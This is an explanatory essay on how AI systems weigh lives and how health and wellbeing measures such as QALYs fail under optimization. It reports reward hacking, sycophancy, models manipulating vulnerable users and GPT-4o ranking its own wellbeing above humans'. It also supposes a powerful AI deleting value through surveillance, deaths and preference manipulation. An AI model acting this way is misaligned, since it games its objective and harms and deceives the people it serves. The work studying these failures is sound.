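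Ruan and colleagues also want affected people to help set the weights and minimum levels, so the two proposals are closer than they sound. The main difference is that Ruan and colleagues produce a number, which an organization can check, while Laukkonen and colleagues leave much more of the target open. An open target suits a personal assistant, whose user can say what she wants and change her mind. It is harder to use for scheduling a hospital's operations, because patients would choose different goals and the hospital can follow only one schedule. Laukkonen and colleagues would give such decisions to communities, with many centres of oversight instead of one. A community would still have to weigh one patient's pain against another's lost years, and might well use something like a QALY to do it.

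## What value do language models put on lives when nobody gives them a measure?

Most chatbots have no QALY formula or flourishing score to maximize, but they still make trade-offs. Suppose a charity asks one whether to spend £1 million on malaria nets in Nigeria or stroke care in Poland. Any recommendation implies a relative value for lives in the two countries, even if nobody wrote that value down. QALYs should therefore be compared with the weights a model applies by default, which researchers have only recently begun to measure.

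### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, adapted a method much like a discrete choice experiment. They showed 23 language models pairs of outcomes, such as a 10% fall in global poverty and the gift of a kayak, and asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The models had to answer A or B. Because answers vary, they usually asked each question ten times, and presented every pair in both orders.

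They then fitted a utility to each outcome, which varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is

P = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. If the means are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. "Utility" here only summarizes a pattern of choices, and a model can have one without caring about anything.

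To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people saved and fitted a curve for each group:

U(N) = a ln N + b.

Suppose a is 0.2 for both American and Japanese lives, and b is 0.46 higher for Japanese lives (invented figures). One Japanese life then has the same utility as N American lives when 0.2 ln N = 0.46, which makes N about 10. Halving the gap in b would reduce N to about 3, so a modest change in a model's answers can change the exchange rate a lot.

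The logarithm also means that the values of individual lives can't be summed as they are in a QALY calculation. Saving 100 people instead of 10 adds only as much utility as saving 10 instead of 1, although it saves 90 more people rather than 9.

The best-known results are for GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones. Its choices implied that one Japanese life was worth roughly 10 American lives, and one atheist's life roughly 10 Christian lives. They also ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. In another experiment, where the outcomes were QALYs for particular individuals, GPT-4o ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some humans. A QALY calculation, by contrast, gives a healthy year the same value whatever the person's nationality or religion.

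These choices were largely consistent. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model chose x over y, y over z and z over x. The rankings also stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions or changed the punctuation.

It is much less clear that GPT-4o would have let ten Americans die to save one Japanese person. The question didn't say that the people in the other option would die, so a model could treat it as a question about which piece of news is better. The model also had to choose even if it had no preference. Mazeika and colleagues noticed that models with no clear favourite often picked the option labelled A (or B) whichever order the options came in, and counted this as indifference. But when *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) let a model say it was indifferent, the main findings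 did not replicate.

There is less evidence on newer models. *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, by the pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium, applied a similar method to later models and found only one, Grok 4 Fast, that valued lives about equally across race and sex. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* covers 2026 models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, but it ranks countries by whether the model trusts them and would welcome their growing influence. That ranking doesn't show how the model values lives, because a model could distrust a government and still value its citizens' lives as much as anyone else's.

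### The same lives in a different document

People rarely ask a chatbot to choose between two outcomes with no context. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) tested whether a model's choices change with the task it is doing. The researchers told five models to make each choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or gave them no context. The 50 outcomes included averting one death and adding one year of life in each of seven world regions, along with sums of money, animals saved and events such as nuclear war. Each model made 122,500 choices.

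The models ranked outcomes in broadly the same order across contexts. The average correlation between a model's rankings in two contexts was 0.96, mostly because the models ranked saving lives above receiving money, and receiving money above being in debt, in every context. Still, on average 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For outcomes about human life alone, the average correlation was 0.88, and it was 0.71 between the two contexts that differed most.

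Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates by dividing one outcome's utility by another's. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. The value of human life relative to $1 million or $100 million varied by a factor of about 1.9. For a tenth of pairs, the highest rate was at least 22 times the lowest, but some of these extremes may be artefacts. The researchers set the utility of "no change" to zero, so when an outcome is barely better than no change, a small difference in its utility can greatly alter the exchange rate.

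For comparison, NICE's new value set raised the median cost per QALY by 59% for treatments that don't extend life. The rates here more than doubled because the model was writing a different kind of document.

When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

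The models' values may not be shifting, since a model writing a Reddit post may choose what it expects Reddit users to choose. Trhlik and colleagues didn't try to separate this from a change in the model's own preferences. The distinction matters more for theories about what models want than for a charity that acts on the answer.

### Do the preferences affect what models do?

A model might consistently choose one outcome over another without doing anything to bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 0.944, so the preferences were at least consistent.

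They then offered the models those outcomes as prizes. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition, and the prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. In one version the outcome was high in the model's own ranking, and in the other it was low. Three AI judges compared the two entries without knowing which was which. Zhou and Ackerman also tried other changes to the prompt, to check that the models could write better or worse when something prompted them to:

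| First version | Second version | How often the first version won |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to make an effort | Not urged | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" | Told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is indistinguishable from chance. Even when offered the prospect of saving 1,000 lives, the models did no better work than when offered no prize. A plain instruction to try hard did improve their work, so the obvious explanations for a null result, such as insensitive judges or models already at their limit, are unlikely.

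This is good evidence that the fitted utilities don't work as motives in current models, at least in writing tasks, though Zhou and Ackerman could not afford to test the most advanced models. It is weaker evidence that the utilities are harmless. A model advising a charity could favor one country's people without trying harder for them, because the advice is itself a choice between outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' donation advice followed their measured preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

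Even a model's choices can differ between a questionnaire and a more realistic setting. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to standard preference questions with their moves in strategic games. The answers implied more concern for the other player's payoff and for the environment than the moves did.

### The price of a wrong diagnosis

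In medicine, researchers can infer a model's weights from its decisions. Suppose a model must either diagnose a disease or rule it out, and it switches to diagnosing when the probability of disease reaches 20%. At that point the two errors must be equally bad in expectation, so

0.2 × cost of a missed case = 0.8 × cost of a false alarm.

The model is treating a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm, whether or not anyone told it to.

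Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, applied a statistical version of this reasoning to diagnoses of heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and colic. They asked GPT-5 (at two reasoning settings), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout for the probability that a patient had the condition, and separately asked them to make a decision or defer. They also inferred the penalty for deferring.

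The models described their own weights badly. Yamin and colleagues asked them how much weight each error should get, then used the answers to work out the best decision for each patient. These decisions matched the model's actual decisions in 24% to 58% of cases, depending on the model. Decisions based on weights inferred from the model's behavior matched in 61% to 82% of cases. The comparison slightly favors the inferred weights, because the researchers had fitted them to the same decisions, but 24% is below the 33% expected from random choice among three options.

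The weights also changed without any new evidence. When the prompt gave no probability, the models sometimes deferred on almost every patient. When the researchers added a model's own probability estimate to the prompt, that model deferred less, as if deferring had become a worse outcome.

Stating the costs in the prompt helped only partly. The models' implied costs usually moved towards the stated ones but often stopped short or overshot. They moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with the most reasoning and 25% with the least. A hospital could use QALYs to calculate how bad a missed heart condition is and tell a model to use that figure, but it couldn't assume the model would. Writing a measure into a prompt gives much weaker control than making it the reward, as the designers of the cancer-dosing program did.

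### Written weights and hidden ones

The main advantage of an explicit measure is that people can find the number they object to. For example, anyone can look up the weight of 0.21 for boys with Duchenne who can no longer walk and argue that it is too low. By contrast, researchers had to infer GPT-4o's weights for Americans from a large number of forced choices, and they still disagree about what those choices mean.

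Explicit weights are also easier to revise. NICE changed its weights by replacing a table. Mazeika and colleagues tried to revise implicit weights by training a small Llama model to match a simulated citizens' assembly, in which another language model played Americans with profiles drawn from census data. Agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, but nobody can inspect the retrained model and read off the weight it now gives to a life in Nigeria.

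In one study of heart transplant decisions, a weighted sum, which a participant can check, predicted people's choices slightly better than the best language model did. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes fitting the sum to each participant's choices and then predicting that person's further choices. Among participants who had also explained their reasoning, the weighted sum was right 82.3% of the time and the best language model 79.2%.

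Still, the values language models put on lives by default resemble people's own to some degree. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, asked GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans which of two life stories they would prefer for themselves. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's did. *UtilityBench* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.71 between language models' and people's rankings of how serious various errors are. But a model that has learned popular opinion may also have learned the public's mistaken ideas about paralysis.

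The better argument for leaving a model without a measure is that such a model may be harder to push to an extreme. An AI that maximized QALYs would always give the last intensive-care bed to Tom rather than Maya, while a model with no single scale might choose differently from one conversation to the next. Without a scale, a model has no total to maximize, and Zhou and Ackerman's results suggest that current models don't make a special effort to get the outcomes they rank highly.

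This is somewhat reassuring about today's chatbots, but inconsistency is a poor safeguard. If the framing changes the weights, a manager who wants an answer that costs less can reword the question until the model gives one. The errors also may not cancel out, because a million conversations in the same setting could lean the same way. When Trhlik and colleagues had five models compare countries on qualities such as culture and democracy, all five leaned further towards poorer countries in video scripts and further towards richer ones when they had no context.

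More capable models may also have more consistent preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found that preferences became more coherent as models grew. But in Trhlik and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and the smallest model was the least.

QALYs could help here in evaluating an AI, without becoming its objective. An evaluator could describe two health programmes that yield the same QALYs in different countries, present the choice to a model in several kinds of document, and check whether it favours one country. That test could reveal a bias like the one in GPT-4o's choices. It would not work for bias against disabled patients, because QALYs can have the same bias.

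## Why does a good measure fail when it is optimized hard?

QALYs can help reveal a chatbot's bias between countries only as long as nobody trains the chatbot to score well on them. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways optimization can break the link between a goal and its proxy. An optimizer can select for errors in the measure, move outside the range where the measure was accurate, act on something that only correlates with the goal, or give other people a reason to game the measure. These failures often happen together.

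### Selecting for error

Suppose a hospital's AI drafts many discharge plans for a patient and picks the one with the highest predicted QALYs. Every prediction is partly wrong, and the AI has probably overestimated the QALYs of the plan it picks. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart and consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure.

Let a plan's score be S = V + X, where V is its true value compared with the average plan and X is the error. If V and X are independent, normally distributed (they follow bell curves) and centred on zero, the average true value of plans with score S is

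E[V | S] = S × var(V) / (var(V) + var(X)).

The fraction is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of V from S, which is the covariance of V and S divided by the variance of S. Because the error is independent of V, the covariance is var(V), and the variance of S is var(V) plus the variance of the error.

If true values have a standard deviation of 0.3 QALYs and errors one of 0.4, the fraction is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. On average, just over a third of any predicted gain is real. The more plans the AI compares, the higher the winner's score:

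| Plans compared | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 0.58 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.43 | 0.88 |

As the search widens, the forecast's overestimate grows from about half a QALY to about one and a half. But the patient still does better each time, so this kind of error is no reason to stop searching.

### When large errors are common

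That result depends on the bell curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare. Suppose instead that true values have a standard deviation of 1 QALY and the scores are exact, except that for one plan in 1,000 a typing mistake adds 10 QALYs. The AI keeps only plans that score above some cut-off:

| Cut-off | Share of kept plans with a mistake | Average true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 2.3 |
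| 3 | 43% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 97% | 0.13 |
| 8 | almost 100% | 0.06 |

An AI that is moderately selective about plans does very well, but one that accepts only the highest-scoring plans ends up with almost nothing but typing mistakes, because these are about thirty times more common than plans that are really worth more than 4 QALYs.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, so very large errors remain reasonably likely. Suppose we keep only the options whose measured score is above a cut-off. If the errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of those options returns to the ordinary average as the cut-off rises. If the errors have thin enough tails and true value has no upper limit, the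 average true value of those options rises without limit. The title calls the heavy-tailed result catastrophic, but it leaves people no worse off than if nobody had optimized.

The outcome can be even worse if the measure's errors depend on the true value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that harm can be unlimited when the largest errors occur among the worst options. This is a realistic worry in medicine, because predictions are least reliable for treatments nobody has tried, and most untried treatments are probably bad.

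El-Mhamdi and Hoang also roughly estimate how much selection is safe when errors have very heavy tails. If the measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, selecting more strictly than the top 49% of options can be counterproductive. Taking only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995, and no survey-based measure of health or wellbeing comes close to that. With normally distributed errors, the link between score and goal weakens much more slowly.

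### Unfamiliar conditions, symptoms and other people

A measure can be accurate wherever researchers have checked it and still fail elsewhere, which Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart. Quality weights come from questions about ten years in a state of health. If an AI could keep someone alive for 150 years at a weight of 0.1, that would count as 15 QALYs, more than a cure that gave them 14 years of full health. Nobody in the surveys considered anything like those 150 years. The relationship between a measure and what it is meant to track can also change at a boundary, as when wind speed exceeds the maximum a gauge can register. The EQ-5D has such a limit at code 11111, its best possible score.

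Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes the measure without changing the goal. Sickness absence is a reasonable sign of workers' health, because ill people miss work. But an AI could reduce absence by docking the pay of anyone who stays at home, and people would then come to work ill. More crudely, it could alter the absence records.

Adversarial Goodhart occurs when people exploit a measure for goals of their own. Its best-known form is the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story in which British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. If a hospital paid its doctors for QALYs gained, they might record new patients as sicker than they were, which would make every recovery look larger.

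### What the objective leaves out

Even a measure with no errors can fail if it omits something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several goods, only some of which appear in the AI's objective. In its example, a recommender system's objective counts advertising revenue and engagement quality but omits content diversity and community wellbeing. Total utility is the sum of the four goods, and because attention and screen space are limited, the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100.

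The same sums work for health. Suppose the goods are health, comfort, friendship and independence, and the AI's score counts only health and comfort:

| Stage | Health | Comfort | Friendship | Independence | AI's score | Total wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The AI's score rises throughout, but total wellbeing rises and then falls below where it started.

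Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem generalizes this. They assume that people want more of every good, that all the goods compete for the same limited resources, and that the AI maximizes a fixed objective that omits some of these goods. They also assume that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Under these assumptions, optimization eventually pushes people's wellbeing below any given level, however low, provided that an omitted good can fall far enough.

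The proof starts from the highest score the AI can reach while keeping wellbeing at or above some level u. From there, the AI can always give up a little more of an omitted good and use the freed resources to raise its score. The highest possible score must therefore lie where wellbeing is below u. This holds for any optimization method, even if the AI doesn't want to hurt anyone.

How worrying the theorem is depends on how realistic its assumptions are. In the table, friendship and independence can't fall below zero, so the final loss is modest. A program that schedules operations can't turn its patients' friendships into operating-theatre time, so the goods it omits are fairly safe from it. The assumptions fit much better for a system that can influence how people spend their money, time and attention. Even then, the result assumes fixed limits on resources, and an AI that created much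 new wealth might leave people better off for a long time before the omitted goods ran down.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by considering how much information an objective contains. It studies objectives that, like a QALY total, score outcomes but not how the AI achieves them. Under the paper's conditions, a very capable AI with a fixed objective of this type brings about a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what people want.

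In Marklund and colleagues' model, the danger comes from the AI's competence. A robot with an untrained controller will probably fall over, while a superintelligent robot pursuing a random goal might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. The argument assumes that nearly all possible outcomes are close to worthless by human standards, which is plausible, and that the AI can reach a vast range of them, which is not true of current systems. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most known cases of AI systems exploiting their objectives have been benign.

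### Waiting times in England

From 2001 to 2005 the National Health Service in England gave its trusts, the local bodies that run hospitals and ambulances, public ratings of zero to three stars. The ratings depended heavily on a few targets, and the chief executive of a trust with no stars risked losing the job. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, report dramatic improvements:

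| Target | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Patients spending over four hours in emergency departments | 23% (2002) | 5.3% (April to June 2004) |
| Patients waiting over nine months for planned admission | 185,000 (March 1998) | 41 (March 2005) |
| Ambulance trusts that reached 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes | 1 of 17 (year to March 2000) | 14 of 17 (year to March 2005) |

The rest of the United Kingdom had no star ratings, so it can be compared with England. In March 2003 almost nobody in England had been waiting over a year for planned admission, compared with 10% of patients on the list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) found that all four countries adopted the same ambulance target but only England met it, and attributes England's success to the public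 embarrassment that the ratings caused. *New Zealand’s emergency department target* reports that Australia's results under a four-hour emergency target also varied with how strongly each state government pressed for it.

But trusts also gamed the targets. A companion paper, Bevan and Hood's *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), reports that an inspection found evidence that staff in a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they were sure they could see them within four hours, which left fewer ambulances to answer emergencies. Others met a limit on how long patients could wait on trolleys by putting the trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

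The worst case closely resembles the situation described by the omitted-goods theorem. Eye clinics in Bristol had a target for new patients but none for follow-up appointments. They met the target by cancelling and delaying follow-ups, and at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

Nobody audited the figures systematically, so it is hard to say how much of the overall improvement was real. In 2004/05, 96% of emergency patients officially spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had. That was up from 69% two years earlier, so waits probably did get shorter, but long waits were still much more common than the official figures showed.

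Shorter waits also didn't necessarily mean better health. *Space, place and (waiting) time* describes research finding that hospitals' total activity hardly rose, and that they met targets partly by treating patients who had waited longest ahead of more urgent ones. *National targets, process transformation and local consequences in an NHS emergency department* cites a systematic review suggesting that the four-hour target had not consistently improved clinical outcomes. Still, Bevan and Hood think nobody would want to return to the old waiting times, and they favour better auditing over abolishing targets.

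### Cost as a proxy for need

A proxy can do harm without anyone gaming it. Many American health systems use algorithms to choose which patients with complex needs get extra support. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a widely used algorithm that treated each patient's predicted health care costs as a measure of need. Sicker patients generally cost more, as *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* explains, but costs also depend on access to care. Black patients had less access, so they cost less than equally ill white patients and received lower risk scores. Correcting the problem would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

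*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* calls this "label bias" because the fault lies in what the algorithm was predicting, so a more accurate forecast of costs would not have fixed it.

A stricter cut-off makes such a bias worse. Suppose costs follow a bell curve, and Black patients cost 0.3 standard deviations less than white patients with the same illnesses (an invented figure). A programme with a cost cut-off that admits half of white patients would admit 38% of Black patients, about three-quarters of the white rate. If the cut-off admitted only 3% of white patients, the rate for Black patients would be about half the white rate, and if it admitted 0.1%, about a third.

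*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the findings came from a single algorithm at one academic medical centre. It adds that Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected version that was much fairer and more accurate. This is a point in favour of measures like the QALY, which at least try to count health directly. A hospital that replaced cost with a direct measure of health would avoid this mistake but take on any biases in the new measure.

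### Training AI against a learned score

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a program that predicts which of two replies a person would prefer. Like a value set, it extends a limited number of human judgements to cases nobody judged. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when training optimizes hard for such a model's score. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 of its judgements. They then optimized replies for a proxy's score and checked how the gold model scored them.

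In one method, the chatbot writes n replies and keeps the one the proxy rates highest. Gao and colleagues tracked how far the chosen replies moved from the chatbot's usual ones with a distance d, the square root of a statistic called KL divergence. The gain in gold score followed

R = d(α − βd),

where α describes how much optimization helps at first and β how quickly the harm grows. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and disappears at d = α/β. If α is 1 and β is 0.2 (invented figures), the peak gain is 1.25 at d = 2.5, and by d = 5 the replies are no better than before training. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall. Larger reward models and more data gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 judgements the proxies were barely better than chance.

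Gao and colleagues point out that normally distributed, independent errors can't explain the fall, because the formula for such errors implies that true value always rises with the score. Heavy-tailed errors could explain it, but Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models and found scores consistent with light tails. It seems more likely that the errors depend on the kind of reply, or that training produces kinds of replies that the judgements didn't cover.

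The problem also occurs in models newer than those of 2022 and in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found much the same curve when developers trained chatbots directly on preferences. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) counts 2,243 runs in which coding agents wrote programs that passed the automatic checker without doing the task.

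When the score comes from users, a system can also raise it by changing the users. In a simple simulation where recommendations gradually change a person's preferences, El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that optimizing the measure harder could make the true outcome worse. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on the approval of simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were vulnerable to manipulation, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else, so the problem would hardly show up in an average approval score.

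In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become excessively flattering. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and concluded that this had weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check. Users' approval of a reply is probably a decent sign of its quality until a system learns to win approval in other ways.

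### How far to push

Moderate optimization helped in several of these cases. English patients waited less, and Gao and colleagues' chatbots improved before they got worse. The four-goods example shows one reason. Health and comfort are scarce at the start, so giving up some friendship and independence for them is a good trade until all four goods reach 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small steps help as long as the objective contains the goods people currently value most at the margin and the AI doesn't waste what it takes from the others. A health measure is therefore a safer target for a system treating very sick people than for one that runs the lives of people who are already well.

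The amount of human judgement behind a proxy also matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable true gain is roughly proportional to

√min(K, log M),

where K is the permitted KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Once K exceeds log M, further optimization brings no more benefit and may do harm. They tested how the peak gain depends on M with proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the formula fitted closely. If it held exactly, 500 times as much data would raise the limit on the true gain by only about 40%.

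Aouad and colleagues also used a large model in place of people, and their theory assumes that true quality follows a bell curve, so real limits could be tighter. Their formula doesn't apply directly to health surveys either. But the UK value set is based on only about 12,000 time trade-off answers, and their result suggests that even a far larger survey might not make it safe to optimize much harder.

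Limiting what a system can do is another way to keep it from optimizing a measure past the point where outcomes start to get worse. Marklund and colleagues prove that, in their model, the right limit on an AI's capabilities avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes. The radiotherapy program, which is permitted only 22 actions, is a practical example.

Finding the right stopping point is harder. Gao and colleagues could see where the gold score peaked because they could measure it, and in England, patient surveys and reports of lost vision revealed what the official figures missed. A developer who looks only at the proxy sees its score keep rising. QALYs and life satisfaction have no gold score, so a hospital whose AI maximized QALYs would need separate evidence about its patients' lives to know when the AI had gone too far.

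## What would a powerful AI do if told to maximize each measure?

Suppose an AI can spend money, run hospitals, influence laws and talk to everyone, and its only goal is to improve one of these measures. Much of what it did would be welcome, such as curing heart failure and preventing car accidents, because both improve almost any score. But it could also change people so that the same life scores better, change who exists through births and deaths, or change how the score is measured.

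The table gives examples of each. "Derived" means the result follows from the measure's definition, and "conjecture" means nobody has shown an AI could do it.

| Measure | Changing the world | Changing people | Changing who exists | Changing the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total QALYs | Cure illness; ban risky pleasures (derived) | Shrink what people regard as their usual activities (derived) | More births; deaths of people with negative weights (derived) | Persuade the public that illness is mild (conjecture) |
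| Total DALYs | Cure illness; ban risky pleasures (derived) | Little to gain, because weights depend on diagnosis (derived) | Fewer births (derived) | Reword descriptions of illnesses (evidence); discourage diagnosis (conjecture) |
| Average life satisfaction | Find people jobs (evidence) | Lower their hopes (derived); drug them (conjecture) | Fewer dissatisfied people (derived) | Coach their answers (conjecture) |
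| Human Development Index | Raise incomes; lengthen schooling (derived) | Make people prefer work to leisure (conjecture) | Fewer children, so more income per person (derived, at first) | Inflate official figures (conjecture) |

A measure's definition shows only what would improve the score. An AI's actions would also depend on its abilities and the resources each option required.

### QALYs

The EQ-5D has no question about liberty, privacy or relationships, so losing them lowers the QALY total only if the loss also harms people's health. Suppose an AI put cameras in every home in England to stop people drinking and smoking, and adults gained an average of 0.01 QALYs a year, or about four days of full health. If one adult in ten became slightly anxious about the cameras, the 0.07 deduction from Ruth's example would make the average loss 0.007. The total would still rise, so the AI would keep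 the cameras. Governments also restrict liberty for health, as with seat-belt laws, but they can decide that a restriction goes too far.

The many people already at the top of the scale would get little from the AI except longer lives. The AI would have no reason to relieve a healthy widower's loneliness unless the loneliness was likely to shorten his life or make him depressed. Even then, it might give him a pill instead of company if the pill were cheaper. The AI could also raise its score by making people less ambitious, because someone who has given up everything except television can truthfully report no problems with her usual activities.

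When a patient's weight is negative, her death can raise the total. A patient with a weight of −0.2 and five years to live contributes −1 QALY, so her immediate death would add 1. Curing her to a weight of 0.8 would add 5, so the AI would choose a cure if it had an affordable one. If Cheng and colleagues' estimate of 1.2% holds for all of England's adults, who number about 46 million, more than half a million people have negative weights. Many of them are probably reasonably happy and want to go on living.

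A positive weight wouldn't protect everyone either. When a patient's health state has a low weight and their care is expensive, as with Duchenne, each QALY can cost far more than it would elsewhere, so an AI maximizing QALYs on a fixed budget would withdraw the care.

The AI could also raise patients' scores without improving their health. It could give people with migraine the EQ-5D between attacks, or it could raise most of the weights in the value set by persuading the next 1,200 people interviewed that illness is easy to live with.

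### DALYs

An AI told to minimize DALYs would gain nothing by coaching patients' answers or lowering their ambitions, because a disability weight depends on the diagnosis.

DALYs can reward killing a very old patient, even though no disability weight exceeds 1, because of how the reference life table counts years lost to early death. Suppose the table lists 12 remaining years for an 80-year-old and 6 for a 90-year-old. A woman of 80 has an illness with a weight of 0.7 and will live to 90. If she lives, she accounts for 10 × 0.7 = 7 DALYs of ill health and 6 of early death, or 13 in all. If she dies now, she accounts for 12. Living ten more years reduces her DALYs from early death by only 6, which is less than the 7 her illness adds.

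An AI told to minimize DALYs would also have a reason to stop people in the healthiest country from living longer, because the table comes from the longest life expectancies observed in any large population. If a new treatment there added a year of life expectancy at every age and researchers updated the table, each of the world's roughly 60 million annual deaths would count for about one more lost year. The total would rise by nearly 60 million DALYs a year, even though nobody had died sooner.

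An AI could also cut the DALYs from complete hearing loss by about 85% by going back to the 2012 description of the condition. Because DALYs measure lost health rather than suffering, an AI that minimized them would have no particular reason to treat the worst pain first. *The Tango of Ethics* points out that some conditions with high disability weights involve little suffering, such as anencephaly, in which a baby is born without part of the brain.

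### Life satisfaction

If people adapt to better conditions, as the rehoused families in Latin America seemed to, an AI that maximizes life satisfaction would gain little from improving those conditions. It would build fewer houses and look for interventions with lasting effects, such as changing people's hopes or brains.

Lowering Maya's hopes of going back to her office could raise her score as much as installing a lift there. An AI that talked to her every day could lower her hopes without saying anything false, by dwelling on how tiring the commute had been and never mentioning the grants available for adapting offices.

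The AI could also change whom people compare themselves with. The top step of the Cantril ladder is the best possible life, and people's ideas of that life come partly from the lives they see. An AI that controlled the news could show fewer successful people and more refugees so that people would rate their own lives higher. Drugs or brain stimulation would be more direct, though the idea that they could keep people satisfied for decades is conjecture.

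*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains in general terms why an AI might do such things. Standard alignment methods treat a person's preferences as fixed. If an AI can change those preferences, and each moment is scored by the preferences the person has at that moment, the AI can score higher by making the person easier to please.

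In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The first one an AI shows him scores −100 because he hates it, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one scores +100. If leaving Bob alone scores 0, the AI breaks even after showing him two and is 100 ahead after three. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a simplified setting in which a person's preferences can change only once, from one set to another. An AI that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the best long-run average score is higher after it than before.

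An obvious response is to score people's lives by some other version of their preferences. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possibilities and find a flaw in each:

| Whose standards score Maya's life | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Hers at each moment | The AI gains by making her easier to satisfy |
| Hers at the end | What she wanted before the AI influenced her counts for nothing |
| Hers at the start | The AI holds her to them even if she has good reasons to change |
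| Those she would have had without the AI | The AI gets no credit for helping her improve on them |
| Hers at each moment, but the AI may not affect how they change | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Hers now, looking only one step ahead | Quick tricks such as clickbait still pay |
| One set that the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose it, and pursuing it may still change her |
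| Every set she could come to have must favour the result over doing nothing | Often only doing nothing passes |

An AI that used the standards Maya had at the start would count her chess for little and keep pushing her back towards the mountains, even though this choice of standards sounds safest. Using people's original standards can also make them miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that used his original standards would make him a poet and keep him in that life even though he hated it.

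### How far can AI shift what people say?

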